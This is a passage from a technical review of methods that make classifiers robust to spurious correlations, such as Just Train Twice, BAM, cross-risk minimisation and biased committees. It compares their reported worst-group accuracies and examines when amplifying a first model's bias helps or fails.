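| Group DRO with true groups | 91.4% | – | – | – |
| Recipe I | 90.8% | 74.7% | 70.4% | 39.8% |
| Recipe I, using all mistakes | 90.3% | 71.4% | 70.6% | 38.1% |
| Recipe II | 91.6% | 70.9% | 72.8% | 37.5% |

On Waterbirds, both recipes match group DRO trained with true group labels. Recipe II and *Learning from Failure* differ by 8 to 14 points on the three datasets with figures for both. This gap doesn't measure the effect of the first model precisely, because the older method's figures come from earlier publications with different training settings.

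Ciranni and colleagues report that the first model's mistakes identified aligned and conflicting images with an accuracy of 89% on Waterbirds and 96% on BFFHQ. Calling every image aligned would score higher, at 95% and 99.5%. If the reported figures are plain accuracies, at most about 31% of the misclassified Waterbirds images and 11% of the misclassified BFFHQ images can have been conflicting. A classifier trained on small synthetic pictures probably also misclassifies many ordinary photographs. This would explain why the extra loss threshold gained more than three points on BFFHQ and almost nothing on Waterbirds. It would also mean that the method succeeded on Waterbirds without a clean list of rare images.

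In UrbanCars, both the background and an object near the car are misleading. On cars for which both were atypical, Recipe I lost only 0.1 points of accuracy, compared with 46.7 for Recipe II and 63.2 for *Learning from Failure*. But Recipe I's accuracy on data like the training set was only 86.4%, about 11 to 12 points below the other two.

The method assumes that a diffusion model exaggerates the bias of its training data. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2026), which shares two researchers with *Diffusing DeBias*, found that this depends on how the images are generated. The same trained model produced a stronger bias than its training data with strong guidance, and a weaker one with little guidance and few steps. In portraits of lawyers from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, changing only the number of steps moved the share that fitted the gender stereotype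 between 94.9% and 98.7%. The researchers suspect that using few steps introduces numerical errors that push some images towards rarer types.

Stronger guidance should therefore produce a more biased first model. In Ciranni and colleagues' tests on Waterbirds, however, Recipe I's worst-group accuracy was 87.9% without guidance, highest at *w* = 1 (90.8%), and 88.3% at *w* = 5. Guidance also makes pictures less varied, so these results don't isolate the effect of bias, but they give no sign that more bias is always better. The number of pictures mattered about as much, with worst-group accuracy rising from 86.3% with 100 pictures in total to 90.8% with 2,000.

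Training the diffusion model on the 19,200 photographs in BFFHQ takes about 14 hours on one graphics processor, even at 64 by 64 pixels, and small datasets may yield poor images. Other researchers use diffusion models to supply the missing rare examples directly. Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, pretrain on generated images balanced across groups and then train on real data. They report results comparable to group DRO, and better ones when the bias is severe. *Debiasing Classifiers by Amplifying Bias with Latent Diffusion* (2025) starts from the images on which a biased classifier has the highest loss and generates more conflicting images from them.

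### Changing the labels, or taking a vote

Cross-risk minimisation changes the labels instead of the images. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, split the training data at random between two networks. Each trains on its own half and predicts the labels of the other half, so its predictions there cannot come from memory. If the network that has not trained on an example predicts label *k* with probability *p<sub>k</sub>*, the algorithm replaces the example's label with *k* with probability

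$$\left(p_k - \frac{1}{K}\right)\frac{K}{K-1}$$

where *K* is the number of classes and *k* is the most likely one. With two classes, this is 2*p<sub>k</sub>* − 1, so a prediction at 0.6 has a 20% chance of becoming the new label and one at 0.95 has a 90% chance. Suppose a network confidently calls a waterbird on land a landbird. The other network will then probably train on it as a landbird, which strengthens its own reliance on the background. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an "echo chamber".

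After training, an example counts as conflicting if either network gets its original label wrong. Group DRO then uses these guesses in place of group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Source of the groups | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, standard training | 66.4% | 54.3% | 67.9% | 67.2% |
| Human labels, group DRO | 86.5% | 88.3% | 73.4% | 73.8% |
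| Cross-risk minimisation, group DRO | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 72.2% |

On Waterbirds, almost all the changed labels belonged to the two rare groups. Across different training settings, the share of changed labels correlated strongly with the final model's worst-group accuracy. This supports the fourth premise, but settings such as the learning rate can affect the final result in other ways.

Cross-risk minimisation assumes that the feature a network learns first is the wrong one. In one coloured-digit dataset, colour predicted the label better than shape did in the training data, but its reliability changed in the test data. The method raised test accuracy on this dataset from 37% to 71%. In another dataset, shape was the unreliable feature, and the method lowered accuracy from 85% to 57%. An engineer cannot determine which case applies from training data that mixes the environments together.

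Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee*, replace the single first model with 30 or 40 small classifiers. Each trains on a small random subset of the data, as few as 10 images for BAR and 300 for CelebA. Such subsets contain few exceptions, so most of the classifiers are biased. They all use the same fixed features, which come from a network trained without labels. If a share *s* of the committee classifies an example correctly, the final model gives that example the weight

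$$w = \frac{1}{s + 0.02}$$

An example that no committee member gets right has a weight of 50, one that half of them get right has a weight of 1.9, and one that all of them get right has a weight of about 1.

On hair colour in CelebA, a classifier with standard training on these features had a worst-group accuracy of 38.5%. Upweighting the mistakes of one such classifier raised it to 64.1%, and the committee raised it to 81.3%. Moving from one classifier to the committee also changed the training data and the formula for the weights, so the further gain can't be attributed to bias alone. On BAR, most of the improvement came from the features. An ordinary network reached 35.3%, standard training on the features reached 60.9%, and the committee reached 62.0%.

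Surprisingly, the method reduces the committee's bias during training. Each member also learns from the final model's predictions on images outside its own subset. As the final model improves, so does the committee, which stops giving large weights to exceptions that the final model already classifies correctly. This raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 81.3% to 85.5%. A strongly biased committee may be most useful early in training, when the final model still needs to learn the easy exceptions.

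### More bias or less memorisation

Most of these methods both make the first model rely more on the spurious attribute and keep it from memorising the rare examples. Either change would raise the model's loss on those examples and so improve the weights.

Lee and colleagues come closest to varying only the first model's bias. Using attribute labels, they removed chosen shares of aligned and conflicting images from the first model's training set and left the final model's training set unchanged. They trained the first model with ordinary cross-entropy, and 1% of the original images were conflicting. The table gives the final model's accuracy on test data without the correlation.

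| Aligned images kept | Conflicting images kept | Conflicting share of first model's data | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs & Cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1% | 58.5% | 62.1% | 53.1% |
| 100% | 60% | 0.6% | 73.9% | 74.0% | 71.0% |
| 100% | 20% | 0.2% | 81.6% | 79.4% | 79.2% |
| 60% | 20% | 0.3% | 75.8% | 75.9% | 63.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 1% | 63.2% | 69.1% | 60.8% |

The first three rows are strong evidence that removing conflicting images from the first model's data causes the final model to improve. It improved by 17 to 26 points, although it trained on the same images in every case.

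The first and last rows have the same correlation between attribute and label, yet the last row is 5 to 8 points better. In the last row, the first model trained on only a fifth of the data, so it had never seen most of the exceptions it later evaluated, and it had fewer images to learn the core feature from. So a stronger correlation can't fully explain the gains in the second and third rows. A stronger correlation also doesn't guarantee a better result. On Dogs & Cats, the fourth row has a smaller share of conflicting images than the second but is 7 points worse, which suggests that the first model also needs enough aligned images to learn the bias well.

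One can separate the effect of bias from that of memorisation by judging every example with a model that has not trained on it, and varying only how biased that model is. Cross-risk minimisation allows this test because it can run without the label changes while keeping the split between the two networks. Pezeshki and colleagues removed each component and found both essential. Extra bias therefore seems to help even when memorisation cannot interfere, at least on datasets where the attribute is easy to learn and contradicts the label in only a few per cent of examples.

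## BAM: bias amplification with one extra variable per training example

Cross-risk minimisation keeps memorisation out of the biased model by testing each example on a network that was not trained on it, but each network then learns from only half the data. BAM trains its first model on all the data. It gives every training example its own variable that can account for the label, so much of the memorising can happen outside the network. BAM discards these variables before collecting the examples the network gets wrong. Li, Liu and Hu kept the images, labels and loss function the same as in standard training.

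### The two stages

For each input *x<sub>i</sub>*, the network *f*<sub>θ</sub> outputs one score per class. The private variable *b<sub>i</sub>* is a list of the same length that starts at zero. The first stage adds λ*b<sub>i</sub>* to the scores:

$$R_1(\theta, b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i) + \lambda b_i,\; y_i\big)$$

Here λ sets the strength of the variables, and λ = 0 gives standard training. The factor for extra weight, which was λ in *Just Train Twice*, is now μ. The full algorithm is:

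1. Train the network and all the variables together on *R*<sub>1</sub> for *T* epochs.
2. Remove the variables, classify every training example with the network alone, and collect its mistakes as the error set *E*.
3. Continue training the same network on data that contains each example in *E* μ times and every other example once:

$$R_2(\theta) = \mu \sum_{i \in E} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

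4. Keep the network from the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data or, without group labels, from the epoch at which accuracy differs least between the classes.

The variables add little to the size of the model. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images and two classes, which makes 9,590 extra numbers.

For the main results, Li, Liu and Hu tried λ = 0.5, 5 and 50. The table gives the best values they found for the other two settings, for BAM and for their rerun of *Just Train Twice*.

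| Dataset | BAM: *T* | BAM: μ | *Just Train Twice*: *T* | *Just Train Twice*: extra weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 20 | 140 | 60 | 140 |
| CelebA | 1 | 50 | 1 | 70 |
| MultiNLI | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| CivilComments | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

### Why isolated examples lean on their variables

Consider a network with a single output and labels of +1 and −1. Let *r<sub>i</sub>* be the pull of example *i*, meaning how strongly and in which direction its loss pushes its output. One training step with learning rate η changes the two parts of the score by

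$$\Delta(\lambda b_i) = \eta\,\lambda^2\, r_i, \qquad \Delta f(x_i) = \eta \sum_{j} K_{ij}\, r_j, \qquad K_{ij} = \nabla f(x_i)\cdot\nabla f(x_j)$$

The number *K<sub>ij</sub>* measures how much a step that raises the output on example *j* also raises the output on example *i*. It is large when the network responds to the two examples in similar ways.

Each variable responds only to its own example, while the network's output for that example also changes when the network trains on similar ones. A landbird on land has thousands of similar pictures that push the output towards "landbird", so the network fits it quickly and its variable changes little. Early in training, the pictures most similar to a waterbird on land are also landbirds on land, so they push its output towards "landbird" while its own variable pushes towards "waterbird". As the variable fits the label, *r<sub>i</sub>* shrinks,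 and the image loses its influence on the network. The network then gets less training in distinguishing waterbirds from landbirds when the background is land.

Li, Liu and Hu plotted the variables for Waterbirds after 20 epochs. The variables for the common groups were close to zero, while those for the rare groups tended to raise the score of the correct class and lower that of the other. The pattern was the same for values of λ from 0.5 to 100. In a version of the dataset with two groups of 1,800 images and two of 200, the variables for the common and rare groups moved further apart between epoch 1 and epoch 100.

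These plots support the mechanism, but Li, Liu and Hu do not report the error set's precision or recall. Their paper therefore does not directly test whether the more biased model picks out rare examples better.

### How much of a pattern the network keeps

With squared loss and a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its parameters, one can calculate how the network and the variables divide the work. Hu, Li and Yu (2019), in *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*, introduced the variables and analysed this case. The pull is now the remaining error,

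$$r_i = y_i - f(x_i) - \lambda b_i$$

and the similarities *K<sub>ij</sub>* stay fixed during training. Call a set of pulls a pattern of strength *s* if the network's response to it is simply *s* times as large:

$$\sum_j K_{ij}\, r_j = s\, r_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

Mathematically, a pattern is an eigenvector of the matrix *K*, and its strength *s* is the eigenvalue. For example, 95 identical photographs with *K<sub>ij</sub>* = 1 between them and 0 with all others form a pattern of strength 95, and five such photographs form one of strength 5.

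In each step, the network's output then changes by η*s r<sub>i</sub>* and the variable's contribution by ηλ²*r<sub>i</sub>*. The two amounts are in the ratio *s* to λ² at every step. Both start at zero, and training ends when they add up to the label, so the network's share is

$$\frac{f(x_i)}{y_i} = \frac{s}{s+\lambda^2}$$

With λ = 5, the network learns 79% (95/120) of the pattern of strength 95 and 17% (5/30) of the pattern of strength 5. Without the extra variables, it would eventually learn both completely.

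Real rare examples also share features with common ones, as in the two-weight model used to explain gradient training. In that model, the core input has size 0.5 and always agrees with the label, while the spurious input has size 1 and agrees with the label in 95 of 100 examples. The table shows the final results of training with squared loss. A positive margin means the model is right when used without the extra variables.

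| λ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Common margin | Rare margin | Left to the variable, common | Left to the variable, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.79 | −0.27 | 0.21 | 1.27 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

Without the extra variables, the fully trained model uses only the core input and makes no mistakes, so its error set is empty. Once λ exceeds about 2.7, the model gets every rare example wrong and every common one right, however long it trains. At λ = 50, the variables account for nearly all of the fit, and the model's own margins are small. The error set still contains exactly the rare examples, because it depends only on the sign of the margin, but a little noise in real photographs would be enough to change the sign of margins this small.

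### Amplification as strong regularisation

Hu and colleagues prove that, in this setting, training with the variables moves the network's parameters along exactly the same path as training with a penalty on their distance from the starting values:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \big(f_\theta(x_i) - y_i\big)^2 + \frac{\lambda^2}{2}\,\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$$

The reason is that each example changes the parameters and its own variable in proportion to the same pull. The total change in the parameters is therefore

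$$\theta - \theta_0 = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i b_i \nabla f(x_i)$$

and what the variables subtract from the gradient equals the gradient of the penalty. The end result is known as kernel ridge regression. In the linearised case, then, amplification is a form of regularisation. *Just Train Twice* already relied on a strong penalty to keep its first model on Waterbirds from fitting the rare images. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2025), which analyses the unwanted kind of amplification in ridge regression, also relates it to the penalty and observes that there may be an optimal strength.

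Early stopping has a similar effect, and in this model it separates the patterns more sharply. If training without the extra variables stops when the network has learned 79% of the pattern of strength 95, the network has learned only 8% of the pattern of strength 5, compared with 17% for the fully trained network with λ = 5. The separation from early stopping disappears if training continues, but with the variables it is permanent. If this account is right, the variables should help mainly by making the length of the first stage matter less.

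The equivalence may not hold for the networks in the experiments. BAM uses cross-entropy, under which the scores can keep growing and never settle at fixed shares. Hu and colleagues found that the two methods gave nearly identical results in a wide network on handwritten digits but differed in a deeper one on photographs. They think ResNet-34, a close relative of the ResNet-50 used on Waterbirds, is probably outside their theory. The usual penalty also pulls the parameters towards zero. In a pretrained network, this does not preserve the pretrained features, whereas a pull towards the starting values would.

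Hu and colleagues originally used these variables to help a network ignore wrong labels. With 60% of the labels in CIFAR-10 corrupted, ResNet-34 reached 82.6% test accuracy with their method, compared with 79.1% with early stopping. BAM does the opposite, giving extra weight to the kind of example that their method was meant to ignore.

### Results on the four benchmarks

The table compares standard training, BAM, and *Just Train Twice* as rerun by Li, Liu and Hu. They chose the settings for both two-stage methods by worst-group accuracy on validation data and averaged three runs.

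| Dataset | Average: standard | Average: *Just Train Twice* | Average: BAM | Worst group: standard | Worst group: *Just Train Twice* | Worst group: BAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 89.9% | 91.4% | 72.6% | 86.8% | 89.2% |
| CelebA | 95.6% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 47.2% | 78.7% | 83.5% |
| MultiNLI | 82.4% | 80.0% | 79.6% | 67.9% | 68.1% | 71.2% |
| CivilComments | 92.6% | 87.2% | 88.3% | 57.4% | 77.7% | 79.3% |

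In the order of the table, BAM's average accuracy is 5.9, 7.6, 2.8 and 4.3 points lower than standard training's, and its worst-group accuracy is 2.4, 4.8, 3.1 and 1.6 points higher than *Just Train Twice*'s. The last gain is smaller than the standard deviation across BAM's runs on that dataset, which was 2.7 points. The gain on CelebA means that about nine more of the 180 blond men in the test set are classified correctly, if they are the worst group for both methods.

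The figures for standard training come from Liu and colleagues. BAM leads the more carefully tuned standard networks of Idrissi and colleagues by 3.7 points on Waterbirds, 3.8 on CelebA and 3.6 on MultiNLI. On CelebA, oversampling the smaller class had reached 82.9% without a first model, almost as high as BAM's result.

The first stage may also have been too short to amplify bias on CelebA and CivilComments. In one epoch of mini-batch training, the network trains on each example once. The example's variable is still zero at that point, so it does not affect the network's update, and BAM discards it before it is used again. With *T* = 1, the first stage is therefore identical to standard training, whatever the value of λ. Unless Li, Liu and Hu count epochs from zero, their best results on these two datasets involved no amplification. The advantage over *Just Train Twice* there would then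 come from something else, such as continuing to train the same model, a different extra weight, or chance. On MultiNLI, where *T* = 2, the variables can affect only the second epoch.

### What the variables contribute on Waterbirds

The best evidence about amplification comes from Waterbirds, where Li, Liu and Hu varied λ directly:

| λ | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 87.1% |
| 0.5 | 89.9% |
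| 10 | 89.8% |
| 30 | 89.7% |
| 35 | 90.2% |
| 40 | 89.5% |
| 50 | 89.5% |
| 70 | 88.8% |
| 100 | 88.6% |

Every positive value of λ did better than zero, by 1.5 to 3.1 points. The gain hardly depends on λ, although λ² grows 40,000-fold from 0.5 to 100. If amplification caused the improvement, one would expect the weakest setting to help much less.

A rough calculation makes λ = 0.5 look even less likely to have amplified anything. The paper gives a learning rate of 0.00001, a batch size of 64 and a momentum of 0.9, which multiplies the total effect of a gradient by ten. It mentions no separate learning rate for the variables. If they shared the network's, then over 20 epochs at λ = 0.5 they could have shifted a score by at most

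$$0.00001 \times \frac{10}{64} \times 0.5^2 \times 20 \approx 0.000008$$

A shift this small could not explain a gain of 2.8 points. Li, Liu and Hu report no spread for these figures, so the 87.1% at λ = 0 may be low by chance.

Long first stages give a clearer picture:

| λ | *T* = 80 | *T* = 100 | *T* = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.2% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
| 5 | 83.5% | 77.4% | 75.7% |
| 20 | 84.7% | 81.8% | 77.2% |
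| 30 | 86.0% | 86.9% | 81.8% |
| 40 | 87.1% | 86.7% | 85.3% |
| 50 | 88.6% | 88.2% | 86.9% |
| 70 | 88.8% | 88.8% | 88.5% |

Without the variables, the first model has presumably memorised many of the rare images by epoch 120, and the final accuracy is below the 72.6% for standard training. With λ = 70, the same delay lowers final accuracy by only 0.3 points. Accuracy also rises with λ, except for one drop of 0.2 points. By the earlier calculation, the variables could shift a score by up to 0.9 at λ = 70 and *T* = 120, which is enough to matter.

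This result fits the linearised theory, in which the variables add little when training stops at the right time but make the timing less important. That helps an engineer without group labels, who has no reliable way to tell when to stop. The result is weaker support for the claim that a more biased model is better in itself, because the variables also keep the network from memorising the rare images.

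An ordinary strong penalty on the first model might do the same. Li, Liu and Hu list such a penalty only for the second stage, so the first model at λ = 0 probably trained without one. They did not compare the extra variables with an equally strong penalty that pulls the parameters towards zero or towards their starting values. That comparison would show whether BAM does more than regularise its first model.

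The extra weight μ also doesn't need precise tuning once it is large enough. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 80.1% at μ = 20 and stayed between 88.4% and 90.1% for all values tested from 70 to 180.

### Continuing one model or training a second

*Just Train Twice* discards its first model and trains the final one from scratch, while BAM continues training the same network. Comparing the two methods therefore doesn't isolate the effect of continuing. To measure that effect, Li, Liu and Hu tried both continuing and restarting on Waterbirds, with the same error sets and λ fixed at 50. They tested first stages of 10 to 120 epochs and three values of μ, with three runs each. Continuing gave higher worst-group accuracy at every first-stage length.

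They conclude that the biased knowledge from the first stage helps the final model. The experiment does not establish this, because the continued network has also had up to 120 more epochs of training. Another possible explanation, suggested by the results of last-layer retraining, is that the second stage only needs to change how much the network uses bird features it already has. A new network would have to learn those features from reweighted data, in which a few images appear 50 to 140 times as often as the rest.

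Continuing to train the same model seems to help less without the extra variables. Setting λ = 0 removes them, so BAM becomes *Just Train Twice* except that it continues training the first model instead of starting a new one. This version scores 87.1% on Waterbirds, only 0.3 points above the rerun of the original method.

### Comparisons with published scores

On MultiNLI, the published score for *Just Train Twice* is 72.6%, higher than BAM's 71.2%. BAM's 3.1-point advantage in the table depends on the lower score from the rerun. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) also lists a lower score for *Just Train Twice* on MultiNLI, 67.5%, and cites Idrissi and colleagues alongside the original paper. These two later figures near 68% suggest that the published score is hard to reproduce, and BAM may well be better under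 equal conditions.

Correct-N-Contrast reaches a worst-group accuracy of 88.8% on CelebA, more than five points above BAM, but is slightly behind BAM on Waterbirds at 88.5%. It uses a standard first model to infer groups and then applies contrastive learning, which trains a network to give chosen pairs of examples similar features and other pairs different ones. Li, Liu and Hu point out that it mainly improves the second stage and suggest combining it with BAM's first stage. These figures don't show whether the combination would work, but the gap on CelebA shows that using the inferred groups better can improve accuracy by more than the gain attributed to amplification.

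The CivilComments scores have a different problem. BAM's 79.3% is about ten points above the 69.1% that Li, Liu and Hu list for group DRO, which trains with group labels. Their rerun of *Just Train Twice* also scores 8.4 points above its published 69.3%. They say they used its published code, but a gap that large suggests they measured performance differently.

CivilComments has two common sets of groups. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy on 16 overlapping groups, one for toxic and one for non-toxic comments about each of eight identities. They trained group DRO on only four groups because it was not designed for overlapping ones. The other version uses a single attribute, whether a comment mentions any of these identities, and measures accuracy on the four groups formed by combining it with toxicity. Li, Liu and Hu describe the attribute this way.

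Merging identities can hide a classifier's failure on one of them. Suppose a classifier is right on 60% of 100 toxic comments about one identity and on 80% of 900 toxic comments about the others. The worst-group accuracy is 60% if the identities count separately and 78% if they are merged. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) instead added groups for pairs of identities, for a total of 72, and every method's worst-group accuracy fell. But accuracy on small groups is hard to estimate, so *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark collection that includes this version of the dataset, had already combined some of the original identities.

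LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar consider the two sets of scores not comparable and leave the 16-group results out of their table. They list four-group scores of 80.4% for group DRO and 78.9% for weighting the classes equally and stopping early. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports 70.6% for group DRO with 16 groups. Group DRO's scores on the two versions therefore differ by about ten points, as much as BAM's apparent lead. BAM's score probably comes from the four-group version, which would put it slightly below group DRO and about level with simple class weighting.

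The choice of groups can affect training as well as measurement, because it determines which settings look best on validation data. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that the success of *Just Train Twice* depended on which subgroups the researchers used.

There is little independent evidence on BAM, although Li, Liu and Hu published it in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. Park and colleagues compare many methods, including *Just Train Twice* and *Learning from Failure*, but not BAM. *Let Samples Speak*, by a separate team (Li and colleagues), also omits it. Their method needs no group labels and reaches 91.1% on Waterbirds, 84.3% on CelebA, 73.1% on MultiNLI and 79.5% on CivilComments, slightly above BAM on all four. It learns its correction from validation data, which has balanced backgrounds on Waterbirds, so better data may explain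 part of its lead there. Their table also lists the 79.5% beside 69.9% for group DRO, so it probably repeats the comparison between two different sets of groups.

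## Data on which amplifying bias fails

The benchmarks used to test BAM and similar methods have much in common. In Waterbirds and the coloured digits, every image has a misleading feature, a few images break the usual link between that feature and the label, and nearly all the labels are right. An engineer without group labels can't easily check whether new data has these properties. When researchers removed the properties one at a time, methods that rely on a biased first model often became less useful or did worse than standard training.

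### Bias magnitude and prevalence

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, distinguish how strong a bias is from how widespread it is. They measure both for features, meaning single values of the spurious attribute, such as a water background. The magnitude of the bias of a feature *a* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the label frequencies in the whole dataset and those among examples with *a*:

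$$\rho_a = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid a)}$$

It is zero if the feature carries no information about the label. The prevalence is the share of examples that have some feature with a magnitude above a threshold θ:

$$\text{prevalence} = \sum_{a:\,\rho_a > \theta} P(a)$$

All other examples are bias-neutral. In the Waterbirds training set, the bias magnitude is 0.96 for water and 0.43 for land. With a threshold of 0.1, both backgrounds count as biased, so the prevalence is 1.

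Kuang and colleagues compared the benchmarks with datasets that were not designed to be biased. COCO is a large collection of internet photographs in which skateboards tend to appear with men. COMPAS contains a commercial program's estimates of how likely convicted people are to reoffend, and these estimates are correlated with race. At the same threshold, the prevalence was 0.08 for COCO and 0.15 for COMPAS, compared with 1 for the benchmarks.

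They argue that low prevalence is normal. For an attribute with two values, let *s* be the share of examples with the first value. If that value raises the probability of its label by *δ*, the other value raises the probability of the opposite label by only

$$\frac{s}{1-s}\,\delta$$

Suppose 80 of 1,000 bird photographs contain a boat, and 76 of those 80 show waterbirds. Waterbirds and landbirds are equally common overall. A boat then raises the probability of a waterbird by 45 points, from 50% to 95%, but the absence of a boat raises the probability of a landbird by only 0.08/0.92 × 45, or about 4 points. The bias magnitudes are 0.83 for photographs with a boat and 0.003 for those without. Only the photographs with a boat are strongly biased, so the prevalence is 0.08. Both values, boat and no boat, can be strongly biased only if each is about as common as the label it goes with, and benchmark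 designers arrange this deliberately.

But some ordinary data has this property too. Kuang and colleagues note that heavy make-up and gender in CelebA follow the same pattern as the benchmarks.

The boat example also shows that sparse bias can leave few rare examples in an error set. Only four photographs, those of landbirds with boats, contradict the pattern. If a first model misclassifies 80% of them and 4% of all the others, it makes about 43 mistakes, only three of them on rare examples.

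### Weak, sparse and absent bias

To test existing methods under these conditions, Kuang and colleagues made four versions each of Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10. In the version with strong, widespread bias, each of ten colours (or types of corruption) goes with its own class 98% of the time. In the strong, sparse version, only one of the ten does. In the weak version, all ten do, but only 50% of the time. In the last version, colour (or corruption type) is not correlated with class.

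The table shows accuracy on conflicting test images, except for the unbiased data, where it shows average accuracy. BiasEnsemble removes likely exceptions from the first model's training data.

| Dataset | Bias | Standard | *Learning from Failure* | With BiasEnsemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Strong, widespread | 48.5% | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Colored MNIST | Strong, sparse | 85.2% | 58.0% | 80.0% |
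| Colored MNIST | Weak | 91.1% | 68.4% | 83.6% |
| Colored MNIST | None | 94.1% | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Strong, widespread | 29.4% | 35.3% | 31.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Strong, sparse | 55.9% | 47.7% | 51.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Weak | 62.5% | 55.0% | 52.1% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | None | 67.9% | 52.0% | 55.6% |

Both methods beat standard training only when the bias was strong and widespread. On unbiased digits, *Learning from Failure* lost 24 points, and adding BiasEnsemble reduced the drop to 10. Applying either method as a precaution, without knowing whether the data is biased, could do considerable harm.

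Kuang and colleagues attribute the failure to bias-neutral examples. When only one colour is biased, about 90% of the digits are neutral. Colour can't help the first model classify them, so the model learns their shapes and its loss on them becomes low. *Learning from Failure* gives an example little weight when the first model's loss on it is much lower than the final model's. The final model therefore learns little from most of the data, even though it could learn the digits' shapes from the neutral examples without interference from colour.

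The measurements support the claim that amplifying bias fails when the bias is sparse. Neutral digits received low weights during training, and accuracy on neutral test digits was 63.7%, compared with 90.3% under standard training. In another test, *Learning from Failure* generally improved as the number of biased colours increased.

The explanation fits the weak version less well. Kuang and colleagues describe its bias as low in both magnitude and prevalence, but each colour has a magnitude of about 0.37, so at the threshold used for COCO its prevalence would be 1. This version contains no neutral examples by their classification. Half of its examples contradict the pattern, so the conflicting examples aren't rare, and a first model would probably learn the digits. *Learning from Failure* also reduced accuracy on aligned digits, from 97.7% to 80.3%, which suggests that its weights disrupted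 learning in general.

All the methods in this comparison weight examples by relative difficulty. *Just Train Twice* and BAM leave correctly classified examples at their normal weight, so they may neglect neutral examples less. But in Kuang and colleagues' tests on MultiNLI, where few pairs contain negation words, *Just Train Twice* had a worst-group accuracy of 73.0%, compared with 76.4% for standard training.

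### Destroying the core feature

If the first model fails because it learns the core feature from neutral examples, one can obscure that feature in its training data. Kuang and colleagues cut each image into square patches and shuffle them, which destroys a digit's shape but preserves its colour. For hair colour in CelebA they convert the photographs to greyscale, and for text they shuffle the words. They then train the final model on the original data. The method requires knowing roughly what the core feature looks like, but not what the spurious feature is.

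On Colored MNIST, this remedy raised the accuracy of *Learning from Failure* to 90.5% under sparse bias, above standard training, and to 91.0% under weak bias, level with standard training. On unbiased digits, average accuracy recovered from 70.2% to 93.2%. The remedy added only 1.3 points under strong, widespread bias, where few examples had misled the first model.

The improvement was less complete on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where the modified method did slightly worse than standard training under sparse and weak bias, and was still more than ten points behind on unbiased data (57.3% against 67.9%). Shuffling patches doesn't remove an object's texture or colour, so the first model can still learn something about the object. The gain also depended on patch size. Under sparse bias, patches eight pixels wide raised average accuracy from 54.2% to 63.1%, while patches of 2, 4 or 16 pixels left it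 at 55.4% or lower.

With *Just Train Twice*, the remedy improved both the precision and the recall of the error set for the worst group, which directly supports the premise that a more biased model picks out rare examples better. Worst-group accuracy rose by 8.5 points on CelebA, 6.4 on CivilComments and 2.7 on MultiNLI, though on MultiNLI it was still lower than with standard training. On Waterbirds it rose from 65.3% to 82.7%. Standard training scored 31% there, far below the 72.6% that Liu and colleagues had published, so this gain may partly reflect a weak baseline.

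### Small groups without a correlation

A group can be small even when its attribute is unrelated to the label. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) built training sets of skin images ranging from 0% to 100% women. In every set, half the lesions of each sex were malignant, so sex does not predict the diagnosis. A first model that used only sex would be wrong equally often on men and women, and making it rely more on sex would not put more of the smaller group in its error set.

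Raumanns and colleagues tested a network that has to learn the attribute, rather than using error sets or extra weights. Their "reinforcing" model has a second output that predicts the patient's sex from the same features as the first. On mostly male data, all their models still did better on men, and the reinforcing model reduced the gap only marginally. They report smaller gaps on balanced and mostly female data, where the standard model already treated the sexes about equally. An adversarial model, trained to remove information about sex, gave similar results. The experiment provides little evidence about amplification itself, because encoding an attribute is different from using it to predict the label.

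### Data without rare examples

If every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land, there are no bias-conflicting examples. A first model that classifies every image correctly by its background leaves *Just Train Twice* with no errors to upweight, so the method becomes standard training. Any mistakes the first model does make are on examples from the common groups, such as blurred photos, and upweighting these doesn't weaken the correlation between bird and background.

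Such data also can't show which feature is the right one, because "waterbird" and "water background" fit the labels equally well. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) explains the problem in causal terms: two models of how the data arose can predict exactly the same training data but imply that different features will remain reliable elsewhere.

In *BiasEdit*, Seo, Park and colleagues (2026) removed every conflicting image from four training sets and trained networks from random parameters. The table gives accuracy on conflicting and aligned test images. "Editing" is their method.

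| Method | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs & Cats | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
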